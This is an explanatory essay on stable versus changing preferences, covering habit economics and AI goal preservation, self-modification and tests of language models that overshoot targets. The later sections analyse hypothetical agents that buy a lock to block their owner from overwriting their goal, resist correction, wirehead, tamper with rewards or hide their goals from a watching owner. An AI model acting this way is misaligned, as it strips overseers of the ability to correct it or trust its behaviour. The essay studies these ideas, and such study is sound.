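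The result concerns keeping options open, so it does not show that satisficers would hoard. Thorstad's objection to treating shuffled goals as equally likely also applies here. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results would not be worrying for an AI that shared human interests, or for one whose decisions could not be redirected. For example, one early training method could not learn to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards could have sent its agent anywhere else. But Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to make agents easier to redirect.

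### Two language models with a target

A system may also fail to stop at "enough" even when its instructions say what enough is. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple tasks. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model saw the current numbers and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

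Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose not to report overall failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure and not to rank the models. The project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives these verdicts:

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one level near a target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two levels near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
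| Harvest two goods with diminishing returns | Failed | Mostly succeeded when told that balancing pays best, otherwise failed |
| Harvest food that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |

In the second task, each level had a target of 100 and moved up or down at random. A model could raise a level by consuming, but if the level was too high, it had to wait for it to fall. The rewards fell when a level went too far above or below its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let the second level climb about 300 above its target by step 30. It then consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept adding five each time, with a few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, which left the level 10,984 above the target.

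In the third task, a model could harvest a total of ten units per step from two goods, and each good became less valuable as its total grew. In one run without the hint about balancing, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest evenly at step 4 but was harvesting only the first good by step 11. It did so until the end and finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. In a run with the hint, GPT-4o mini favored the second good and finished with 125 units of the first and 1,105 of the second.

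The regrowing food caused milder problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the regrowth, though it never used up the food. GPT-4o mini let plenty of food build up and then harvested too little, cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units.

Many of these failures followed a period of success, and some runs went well to the end. Pihlakas and colleagues report that a model rarely recovered once it had begun to fail. The models still had plenty of room in their context. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible explanations. The models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions, or fallen back on maximising a single number. Training that simply adds rewards may also have encouraged extremes. For example, if two goods are worth the sum of their amounts, ten units of one are as good as five of each. If each good is worth the square root of its amount, ten units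 of one are worth about 3.2 and five of each about 4.5. Long repetition may also have shifted the models' internal states, somewhat as boredom or fatigue affects people.

The logs fit copying better than a lasting desire for more. Adding five each time looks like continuing a sequence of numbers. In another run, GPT-4o mini's consumption of the second good went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 near the end, although the level was more than 200 above its target. A maximiser would have had no reason to count down, and a model tracking the target should have stopped consuming at once. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours copying as the explanation, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appeared only when the models had two objectives.

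These failures also differ from the hoarding that Bostrom describes. His agent gathers more resources to make achieving its limited goal more certain, whereas GPT-4o mini moved further from its target and lost reward by doing so. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether capable agents with satiable goals would seek resources. They show that a model can understand a limit, follow it for dozens of steps and then stop following it.

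Both models date from 2024, and there seems to be no replication on current models. A related test in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) gave language-model agents stated needs and let them request shares of a common resource. When GPT-4.1 Mini agents had the goal of maximising total welfare, their average overclaim ratio, a measure of excessive requests, was 0.64 with no cap on requests and 0.07 with a visible cap. It fell to 0 when the agents also had a rule to request only what they needed. The comparison was exploratory and did not test whether agents would keep to such a rule over a hundred steps with two needs to balance.

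## A music lover over the years: changed tastes or one lasting taste

A woman who went to one concert a year at 20 goes to one a week at 50. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should look for an explanation other than a change in her taste in music, which is the one most people would give. Their title is a Latin proverb that says there is no point in arguing over tastes, and people usually take it to mean that tastes are personal. Stigler and Becker thought that people don't argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

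They proposed this as a working assumption, without claiming they could prove it directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. An economist who assumes stable tastes has to keep looking for changes in prices, incomes or skills to explain new behaviour, whereas one who explains it by a new taste has nothing more to say about it.

### Skill instead of taste

Stigler and Becker's explanation depends on what people's preferences are about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on what they want to do with it, such as keep warm or build a shelter. Stigler and Becker treat all goods as ingredients in this way. A listener combines time and skill to produce what they call music appreciation, which is what she wants. Listening also builds her skill, so later hours produce more appreciation.

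Suppose an hour of music gives the music lover S units of appreciation, where S is her skill, and each hour of listening means giving up other activities worth 1 to her. If M units of appreciation are worth 2√M to her, she does best by listening for S hours. When her skill doubles from 1 to 2, she listens for twice as long and gets four times the appreciation. She still values appreciation by the same formula, but each unit now takes her half an hour instead of an hour.

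Her preferences about how to spend her hours do depend on her history. At skill 1, a second hour of music would add 0.83, so she would rather do something else. At skill 2, it adds 1.17, so she keeps listening. Stigler and Becker accept that one can also describe the change as a rise in the value of time spent on music. In the language of habit models, her skill is her preference memory.

In their full model, the listener also knows that listening today will make her more skilled tomorrow. She therefore listens more when young than her immediate enjoyment would justify. This motive weakens as she gets older and has fewer years left to use the skill. Stigler and Becker explain differences between people in much the same way. Educated people may listen to more classical music because their education helps them gain skill from it, even if their underlying taste is the same as everyone else's.

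A music lover may listen less as her skill grows if the value of additional appreciation falls quickly, because she can get all she wants in less time. The table compares the first formula, 2√M, with a second, 10 − 1/M. Demand is elastic under the first, meaning that a fall in the time needed for each unit of appreciation raises the amount she wants by a larger proportion. Demand is inelastic under the second, so the amount rises by a smaller proportion.

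| Skill | Hours (elastic) | Appreciation (elastic) | Hours (inelastic) | Appreciation (inelastic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The top row applies to harmful addictions. Stigler and Becker suppose that heroin users want euphoria, and that past use makes euphoria harder to produce. If demand is inelastic, users take more heroin as this capacity declines, even though they get less euphoria. In this model, heroin use grows because demand is insensitive to price, which reverses the usual view that addiction causes the insensitivity. This suggests using elasticity as a test. If use grows with experience, the addiction is probably beneficial, like music, when demand is elastic, and probably harmful when demand is inelastic.

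### A price rise that has not happened yet

Becker later developed this idea with Kevin Murphy in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, as Demuynck and Verriest (2012) describe it in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, past use builds up a habit stock called the "stock of addiction". People in the model have stable preferences and know that what they are choosing is addictive, but they may choose it anyway if the gains outweigh the drawbacks, including those of future addiction (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001).

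The model predicts that people will cut back on an addictive good as soon as they expect its price to rise. A two-period example from *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* can show why. A consumer who consumes z now, after consuming y last time, gets

3z − ½z² + ½zy − ⅜y²

The third term makes consumption now more valuable if there was more of it before, and the last is the harm from past consumption. The consumer starts with no habit, does not discount the future, and pays a price of 1 per unit. The paper works out the first two rows of this table, and the other two follow from the same formula:

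| When a tax of 0.3 applies | Consumption in period 1 | Consumption in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 3 |
| Period 1 only | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Period 2 only, announced in advance | 1.9 | 2.65 |
| Both periods | 1.7 | 2.55 |

In the third row, consumption falls from 2 to 1.9 before anyone pays the tax. The consumer expects to buy less in period 2, so a habit carried into that period is worth less. The model also predicts that a permanent tax reduces consumption in period 1 by more than a temporary one does, as the last row shows.

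Someone who never thought ahead would also consume 2 and then 3 without the tax, but the announcement would not change what they consumed in period 1. With these numbers, the two consumers behave the same while the price stays at 1, but their responses to the announcement differ.

Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the model in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, using annual cigarette sales per person in US states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated that a permanent 10 per cent price rise reduced consumption by 4 per cent in the short run and 7.5 per cent in the long run. Temporary price changes had smaller effects than permanent ones, as the model predicts.

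Sales figures are an imperfect guide to smoking, because smokers who expect a price rise may stock up beforehand. Demuynck and Verriest cite work by Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst showing that tests of this kind tend to find addiction wherever population totals change slowly from year to year, so milk can look more addictive than cigarettes. Many of these studies also imply implausible discount rates, some of them negative.

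The model's assumption that people foresee their own addiction is also doubtful. *Preference Discovery* cites evidence that people fail to predict changes in their own tastes, although they seem fairly good at predicting how much they will enjoy familiar experiences in the near future. A young person who doesn't expect to become a skilled listener has no reason to practise for it.

### Can consumption capital explain anything?

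Stigler and Becker use the term "consumption capital" for the skill or capacity that a person gains from past experience. Callahan (2001), in an essay also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objects that they have defined changes of taste out of existence. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, an economist can always say that their vanilla capital has grown. As long as nobody can observe this capital, the explanation fits any switch, just as Shah's utility function fits any twitching robot.

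Stigler and Becker call their own hypothesis "trivial" because it is only the claim that economists should apply their standard methods as widely as possible. But they also consider it a demanding challenge, because it means economists should not leave difficult cases to other disciplines.

The objection is weaker against models that specify where the capital comes from and what it does. Evidence that smokers never responded to announced price rises would count against Becker and Murphy's model. For music, researchers could measure skill separately, for example by asking listeners to tell two performances apart. If a listener's hours tripled while her scores stayed the same, skill would be a poor explanation for the increase.

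### What a smoker with a short memory would never buy

It is possible to test habit models without choosing a formula for utility. Suppose that a smoker's enjoyment in each quarter of the year depends only on how much they smoke in that quarter and how much they smoked in the one before. Suppose too that they know future prices, and ignore interest and discounting. An observer records two separate episodes, in which all their other purchases are the same:

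| | Packs in the quarter before | Packs in the middle quarter | Price per pack in the middle quarter | Packs in the quarter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 11 | 10 | £4 | 11 |
| Second episode | 11 | 12 | £5 | 11 |

No fixed utility function with a one-quarter memory can explain these purchases. The smoker could have swapped the two middle quarters, buying 12 packs at £4 and 10 at £5. Because the quarters on either side match, the smoker's total enjoyment would have been the same, but the middle quarters would have cost £98 instead of £100, leaving £2 for something else.

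A smoker with a two-quarter memory might have a good reason for the same purchases. Perhaps they smoked heavily two quarters before the second price and hardly at all two quarters before the first. To rule out a two-quarter memory by swapping, the observer would need two matching quarters on each side. A longer memory requires more of the surrounding quarters to match, and real records rarely contain such pairs.

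In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2009) developed a test that does not need exact matches. It divides the price of tobacco in each quarter into two parts, the value of smoking now and the effect on the smoker's welfare in the next quarter. Neither part is observable, so a computer searches for values that add up to the actual price and are consistent with a single concave utility function, which roughly means one where extra amounts add less and less. The search also tries a range of discount factors. If it finds suitable values, some fixed utility function would have led the household to buy exactly what it bought. If there are none, no such function exists for that length of memory.

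Crawford applied the test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, using a survey from 1985 to 1997 that followed each household for up to eight quarters. To see how demanding each model was, he also tested random spending patterns:

| Model | Real households that pass | Random patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible choices within each quarter's budget | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Lifetime plan with no habits | 4.6% | 3.1% |
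| Lifetime plan, tobacco habit lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| Lifetime plan, tobacco habit lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 79.8% |
| Lifetime plan, one-quarter habits in all goods | 98.5% | 90.9% |

Crawford concludes that habits make the model fit the data considerably better, but warns that the more flexible versions are much harder to refute. The last column supports the warning. Real households passed the one-quarter tobacco test no more often than random patterns did. They passed the two-quarter test about 11 percentage points more often, but most random patterns passed it too. If the memory were as long as the record, no household could fail.

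Failing the test is not strong evidence against a household's consistency either. Crawford used a national average interest rate, and half of the households that failed the one-quarter test passed when that rate was changed by half a percentage point.

Demuynck and Verriest tested the version of the model that includes a habit stock on 671 households from the same survey that bought tobacco in each of eight quarters. Assuming households could borrow freely, 52.6 per cent passed, compared with 37.6 per cent of random patterns. This gap of 15 points was larger than the 3-point gap for a one-quarter memory. For a two-quarter memory, random patterns passed slightly more often than real households did. A stock that fades gradually therefore seems to describe smoking better than a memory with a sharp cut-off. But the survey did not record how much people had smoked before it began, so Demuynck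 and Verriest had to estimate each household's initial stock.

*When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* applies a similar test to breakfast cereal. It assumes that people want characteristics such as sugar, fibre and whole grains rather than particular cereals, which is close to Stigler and Becker's view of goods as ingredients. The data cover 2,282 households in two American towns in 2010 and 2011. When the model included one-period habits for sugar and sodium, 54.7 per cent of households passed, compared with 52.4 per cent without habits, a difference of 53 households.

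Most failures occurred because the prices of the cereals a household bought did not match any set of values for the characteristics, a problem unrelated to habits. When the test treated each cereal as a separate good, 99.6 per cent of households passed if the model allowed for habits and 92.6 per cent if it did not. Treating all 23 characteristics as habit-forming left the pass rate unchanged, so the results are not evidence that sugar or sodium is more habit-forming than the other characteristics. The typical period was about 14 weeks long, so a craving that lasted only a few days could not have shown up as a link between one period and the next.

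### Habits or different kinds of people

People who went to a concert last month are more likely to go this month. This may be because going to concerts creates a taste for more of them, an effect economists call state dependence. It may also be because some people have always liked music more than others.

Suppose half of a town's residents go to a concert in nine months out of ten and the other half in one month out of ten, and that going never affects whether they go again. Of those who went last month, 82 per cent will go this month, compared with 18 per cent of those who didn't. Someone who saw only these two figures might wrongly conclude that concerts are highly addictive.

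Following individuals shows the mistake, because a keen concertgoer in this town is just as likely to go after a month without a concert as after a month with one. Seeing this takes many months of data per person, and a typical survey has only a few. Crawford, and Demuynck and Verriest, avoid part of the problem by testing each household separately, so that a difference between smokers and non-smokers cannot be mistaken for a habit. They cannot rule out slow changes within a household, such as an illness that gradually puts someone off smoking. An experiment could give stronger evidence. If researchers gave free tickets to randomly chosen residents, and these residents later bought more tickets than the others, the concerts themselves would be the likely reason.

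Even a full record of one person's purchases does not by itself distinguish habits from anticipation, in which people's present enjoyment depends on what they will consume later. Someone might listen to a symphony on Monday and hear it in concert on Tuesday because Monday's listening improves the concert, or because the coming concert makes Monday's listening more exciting. Either way, total utility includes a value for each pair of neighbouring days, and the only difference is whether that value belongs to the later day or the earlier one. Crawford and Polisson (2013) prove in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* that a finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases cannot separate the two explanations without further assumptions about utility, such as a habit stock that includes the whole past.

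### Changing one's mind about what matters

These tests all check whether one fixed utility function could have produced a person's choices. Some philosophers instead allow the function to change. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats a change of preference as a judgement the person makes, which need not follow automatically from fixed desires and new information. His model extends Richard Jeffrey's theory of how a change in some of a person's beliefs should spread to the others.

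For example, suppose a ticket gives the music lover a 60 per cent chance of an opera, worth 10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance of a string quartet, worth 5. The ticket is worth 8. Its value falls to 5 if she learns that the performance will be a quartet. It also falls to 5 if she learns nothing about the programme but decides that opera is worth no more to her than a quartet. An observer could not tell from her lower offer which had happened, but could find out by offering her a ticket that guaranteed an opera. She would still pay 10 for it if she had only learned about the programme, but 5 if her tastes had changed.

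Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Preference change and conservatism* that Bradley's model is unrealistic, leaves out an important way preferences change, and ignores relevant information within the preferences themselves, such as how similar two options are. But the model does allow for changes that are not reactions to news. Stigler and Becker could still redescribe the second case as a loss of opera skill.

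In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how people should make decisions if they expect their values to change. He proposes that they take a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each option. Suppose that at 30 someone values a life with music at 4 and a life without it at 6. If they take up music, they will value that life at 9 when they are 50. If they don't, they will still value their life at 6. With equal weights for the two ages, the life with music has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If the present self gets four fifths of the weight, it has the lower average, 5 to 6.

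The averages make sense only if a 9 at age 50 means the same as a 9 at age 30. Stigler and Becker avoid this problem by giving their listener one utility function throughout her life. She can compare possible lives by how much appreciation each would bring, without having to weigh two selves against each other.

A change of preference is more than a redescription when a person reverses her ranking of the same two complete lives. A single utility function over whole histories can make her want different things at different ages, but it cannot produce that reversal. Suppose that at 30 a woman chooses between two retirement plans, one that will pay for opera and one for sailing. She correctly expects to be a skilled listener by retirement, and she chooses sailing. At 50, although nothing unexpected has happened, she prefers the opera plan. No single ranking of whole lives fits both preferences.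 If she had only ever wanted appreciation, and opera was going to give her more of it, she would have chosen the opera plan at 30.

In practice, it is hard to be sure that nothing unexpected has happened, especially since people predict their own tastes badly. One could ask her at 30 which plan she would want if she turned out to love opera at 50. If she says opera, then by switching later she only does what she already wanted. If she still says sailing, and would pay to stop her older self from switching, she does not see the love of opera as a skill that will serve her present tastes.

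## From paperclips to stamps: telling a changed goal from a fixed one

Suppose a woman would pay to stop her older self from switching retirement plans. She expects to want something different later, and she objects to that now. Researchers could similarly ask a machine whether it would give something up to restrict its later choices. The answers would help them tell apart some agents that have behaved identically so far, but only if we assume something about the goals those agents might have.

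The example used here is an illustration and does not come from the literature. A machine makes one item in each of ten periods. It makes paperclips in periods 1 to 5 and postage stamps in periods 6 to 10. Four different agents could leave this record:

- The scheduler has one fixed goal. It gets a point for every clip it makes in the first five periods and every stamp it makes in the last five.
- The loyalist gets a point for every clip, whenever it makes it. It knows that its owner will overwrite this goal after period 5 with one that counts only stamps.
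- The adapter expects the same overwriting, but it scores each period by the goal it will have in that period.
- The short-sighted agent has the same two goals in turn, but it considers only the points it can get in the present period.

### Three offers in period 3

Suppose in period 3 we make three separate offers to fresh copies of each agent. An agent that accepts an offer gives up the clip it would have made in that period.

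- The tool produces three extra stamps during periods 6 to 10.
- The lock fixes the agent's goal on clips until the end, so it goes on making clips and the owner can't overwrite the goal.
- The switch gives the agent an effortless goal from period 6 onwards. The agent then stops making anything, and its new goal gives it 2 points for each idle period.

The table shows the total from period 3 onwards as each agent would calculate it when deciding. The first number in each sum comes from periods 3 to 5 and the second from periods 6 to 10. The short-sighted agent counts only period 3.

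| Agent | No offer | Tool | Lock | Switch | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Tool |
| Loyalist | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Lock |
| Adapter | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Tool and switch |
| Short-sighted agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The loyalist refuses the tool because it places no value on stamps now, even though it will spend half its life making them. The scheduler and the adapter both want the tool, but they disagree about the switch. The scheduler counts five idle periods as five missing stamps, while the adapter counts them as ten points because by then it will have a goal that idleness satisfies.

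The loyalist buys the lock to keep its present final goal from changing, which is called goal preservation. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the usual reason for expecting this of capable agents, which is that an agent is more likely to work towards its present goals in the future if it still has them then. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes a strong version of the argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict would alter that function.

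The loyalist protects its goal only when doing so leads to more clips, so "never" is too strong. If someone offered it six clips for turning down the lock, it would get 3 + 6 = 9 clips instead of the 7 it would get with the lock, so it would let the owner overwrite its goal. It would also be indifferent to a free version of the switch, because it expects no clips after period 5 in any case and doesn't care whether stamps or idleness take their place.

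Dennis was responding to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who argues that a fully autonomous agent would be able to change its utility function. The loyalist could also change its own by accepting the switch, but it has no reason to.

### Which goal judges the future?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument for goal preservation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and looked for cases in which it fails. In their model, every action combines an ordinary move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. Real agents have far less control over themselves, but this makes the reassuring result stronger, because an agent that refrains from changing its goals with this much freedom should also refrain with less.

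Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up with a discount factor γ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues then define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate a possible future:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy, or its future one | Seeks a goal that is easier to satisfy |
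| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | Avoids changes that its present goal counts as harmful |

The adapter is a hedonistic agent, and Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent cannot do better than giving itself a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can get. The clips example fits within their limits if all the points are halved, making an item worth 0.5 and an idle period worth 1. The adapter had to wait until period 6 for its effortless goal. If it could have changed its utility function freely, as the theorem allows, it would have adopted such a goal in period 1 and might never have made a clip.

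Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goal with one that always gives full marks. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and then only has to make sure nobody restores the old goal. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its full marks, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues think milder outcomes are also possible, in which the agent doesn't mind being turned off.

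The ignorant agent looks ahead but overlooks how modifications would affect its later behaviour. The theorem about it assumes that its beliefs, its utility function and all the policies it could adopt do not depend on the record of past modifications. Under these conditions, swapping one modification for another never changes the value the agent calculates. The agent therefore may or may not modify itself, and the main danger is an accident. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock that damages its computer, because it assumes it will keep choosing sensible moves afterwards.

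An ignorant agent is easy to confuse with a short-sighted one. In period 3, an ignorant version of the loyalist expects to make eight more clips because it doesn't foresee the overwriting. It calculates that each of the three offers would leave it with seven, so it refuses them all, as the short-sighted agent does. A fourth offer can distinguish them. Suppose a different tool means one fewer clip now but three extra clips in period 4. The ignorant agent expects 7 + 3 = 10 clips and accepts, while the short-sighted agent refuses because it would lose a clip now.

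The short-sighted agent is none of the three kinds, because its discount factor is 0, which the definitions exclude. If they allowed 0, the formulas for the ignorant and realistic agents would become identical, and both would describe the short-sighted agent. The two formulas differ only in how they predict the future, and a discount factor of 0 gives the future no weight.

### When a goal protects itself

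The third theorem concerns realistic agents, and it is the one that supports Omohundro. It has several assumptions:

- The agent's beliefs and its original utility function don't depend on the record of modifications.
- Its beliefs give every possible observation some probability.
- It starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic standard.
- It knows what each modification would do to it.

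Everitt and colleagues prove that at every point such an agent actually reaches, its current policy will choose an action as good, by the original goal, as the one the original policy would have chosen. The proof goes one step at a time. A policy that would choose badly after some possible observation has a lower expected value than one that wouldn't, so an agent that has acted optimally so far won't choose it as its next policy. The agent will therefore act optimally at the next step too.

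This allows harmless modifications. For example, the agent may rewrite its code to run faster, as long as it still chooses equally good actions. It may even adopt a policy that would perform terribly in situations it is certain to avoid.

Bill Hibbard showed earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent leaves its utility function alone if it modifies itself only when this strictly increases the value it expects. He required a strict increase because the effort would otherwise be wasted. He noted that his result agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It could replace its utility function only after proving that this was useful according to its present one. Everitt and colleagues dropped the requirement of a strict gain, so their agent may choose freely between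 equally good options. This matters because Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never self-modifies. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which has other optimal policies that wreck it.

The scheduler fits the theorem, but the loyalist fits only in part. The loyalist evaluates the future realistically, but its owner changes its goal, and Everitt and colleagues left out changes that others make. Similar reasoning still explains why the loyalist buys the lock: losing its goal would mean five fewer clips, while buying the lock means only one fewer.

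Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its present utility function. Intelligence therefore does not guarantee that an agent will preserve its goal. The adapter predicts the future as well as the loyalist does and still gives up its goal. Gallow's finding that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping them also assumes that the agent judges its future by its present desires.

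"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original goal. If the owner programmed the loyalist to make clips by mistake and always wanted stamps, the loyalist will still buy the lock. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist this kind of correction. They describe two related problems. If designers plan to update an agent's utility function as it learns what people want, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. An agent that sometimes explores at random may remove the exploration, because random moves usually lower its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with evidence. A realistic chess player won't change its goal of getting rewards, but it might alter the chessboard program so that it receives them without winning.

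A history-dependent goal partly avoids the problem of correction. Suppose the machine's goal is to make whatever its owner last asked for, with one point for each correct item, and it knows that the owner will ask for stamps after period 5. This goal stays the same when the owner's request changes. The machine expects 3 + 5 = 8 points without the lock and 2 with it, so it has no reason to resist the change. But it may have a reason to influence the request. If it could make either two clips or one stamp per period, it would gain five points by persuading the owner to keep asking for clips.

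### How a fixed goal can imitate a changed one

The answers to the three offers do not prove that an agent's goal changes. The scheduler is the only one of the four agents with a fixed goal, and its goal is very simple, but a fixed goal can depend on everything the agent has observed and done, including which offers it has accepted. The next table gives fixed goals that lead to the same answers the other three agents gave. All of them award one point for each clip in the first five periods. In the last five periods, anything the table does not mention is worth nothing.

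| Agent imitated | What counts in periods 6 to 10 | No offer | Tool | Lock | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist | 1 for the first stamp in a period, 2 for a clip made under the lock, 1 for an idle period after the switch | 8 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Adapter | 1 for each stamp, 1 for a clip made under the lock, 2 for an idle period after the switch | 8 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Short-sighted agent | 1 for the first stamp in a period | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

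All three imitators make clips and then stamps if nobody offers them anything. The loyalist's imitator scores exactly five points more than the loyalist in every column. Adding the same amount to every option does not change which is best, so the two would still make the same choice if the lock had a higher price or a shorter term. For example, a lock that lasted only two periods would give the loyalist 4 instead of 3, and the imitator 9 instead of 8.

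A cleverer offer might expose these particular imitators, but another imitator would pass that test too. For any policy, Shah's construction for the twitching robot, which Everitt and colleagues had already used in much the same form, gives a fixed goal that makes the policy optimal. If we apply it to the adapter's policy, including its answers to every possible offer, no experiment on the adapter's behaviour can distinguish the resulting fixed goal from a changing one.

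Conversely, we could say that the scheduler gets a new goal at the start of every period, namely to do whatever it would do in that period. We could also say that the adapter's goal stays the same, because the adapter always wants as many points as possible by the current standard, much as Stigler and Becker's music lover always wants appreciation.

Whether an agent has changed its policy also depends on how "policy" is defined. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as a change of policy. A program that learns by trial and error may choose differently when it returns to the same position, but its learning rule already determined how it would respond to each possible history, so it has followed one policy all along. If a policy were defined as a rule that assigns a choice to each position, the same program would have changed its policy many times.

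### What the offers can show

We can learn more from the offers if we limit which goals we consider. Suppose an agent's goal depends only on what it makes in each period, and it always prefers making a clip in period 3 to making nothing. Suppose also that it looks ahead, understands the offers, and can make clips, stamps or nothing in every later period.

If this agent had a fixed goal, it would never buy the lock, because without it the agent could make the same clips in periods 6 to 10 and also keep the clip from period 3. It wouldn't buy the switch either, because it could be idle without it. If an agent buys either one, at least one of the assumptions must not hold for it, and an obvious possibility is that it expects its goal to change.

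This reasoning excludes the loyalist's imitator, an agent that values a clip more if it made the clip under a lock. Whether we should exclude it depends on the agent. A person might well value an act more for having promised to do it. We have no reason to expect this of a machine that makes office supplies unless its designers wrote it in or its training encouraged it.

Refusing the lock and the switch shows much less. The short-sighted agent's imitator belongs to the restricted class, since its goal refers only to stamps and clips. It is a scheduler satisfied by one stamp a period, so it has no use for the tool. We could tell the two agents apart by announcing that the machine will break down after period 5 and offering a repair in exchange for one clip. The scheduler accepts because it gets 2 + 5 = 7 with the repair and 3 without it. The short-sighted agent refuses this offer too.

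An agent that buys the lock might have a stable goal but expect to lose control of its actions. The owner may be planning to force it to make stamps without changing its goal. We could test this in period 7 by offering to release the agent in exchange for one stamp. The agent will accept if it still wants clips, because the stamp is worthless to it, and refuse if the owner has overwritten its goal, because it now wants stamps.

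Real experiments use the same method of finding a situation in which two goals lead to different actions. Thorstad cites a study by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. It behaved well in training, but in places with plenty of keys it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys and opening chests had gone together in training, so its success there didn't show which goal it was pursuing. He also cites an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation when it was moved elsewhere.

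In these two cases, the agents may have pursued the same goal before and after, with the new surroundings only revealing what it was. To find out whether a goal had changed, a researcher would have to return the agent to the original setting and check whether it behaved as it had before. Even this would not be enough if the goal referred to the past, because the agent would return with a longer history. Restoring a saved copy would remove the extra history, but it would also undo any change to the goal.

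A capable agent could also give misleading answers. Thorstad notes that agents with goals people would object to may have incentives to hide them. Suppose the loyalist thinks that its owner is watching and that, if it bought the lock, the owner would remove the lock and overwrite the goal at once. It would then expect no more clips if it bought the lock and three if it didn't, so it would refuse all three offers and look like the short-sighted agent. Examining the program directly might help, since overwriting the goal in a simple program leaves an edited line of code. But Thorstad observes that even current AI systems are still hard to interpret.

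### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

So far, the loyalist's reason for buying the lock has been arithmetic. Some philosophers think it would not be a mistake for the loyalist to decline the lock and let its goal go.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). An agent can have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends to press it, his means suit his end, whatever we think of that end.

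Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict how AI systems would behave whatever their final goals were, so they could not assume that an AI would have good reasons for its goals. They needed goal preservation to follow from means-rationality alone. Southan and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because an agent can take every required means to a goal while it has that goal, and no longer needs those means once it has abandoned it. The agent can therefore change its goals without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

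They claim that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning its goal. They don't predict that AI systems will do so, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal. If she doesn't press it, she will wake up on the second day with no interest in the wall, and she knows this. Suppose she paints all through the first day without pressing the button. Southan and colleagues hold that she is never irrational, because on the first day she was working towards her goal and on the second she no longer had it.

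Critics reply that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides to leave the button alone. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows there won't be one unless she keeps her goal. So she fails to take a necessary means to something she wants.

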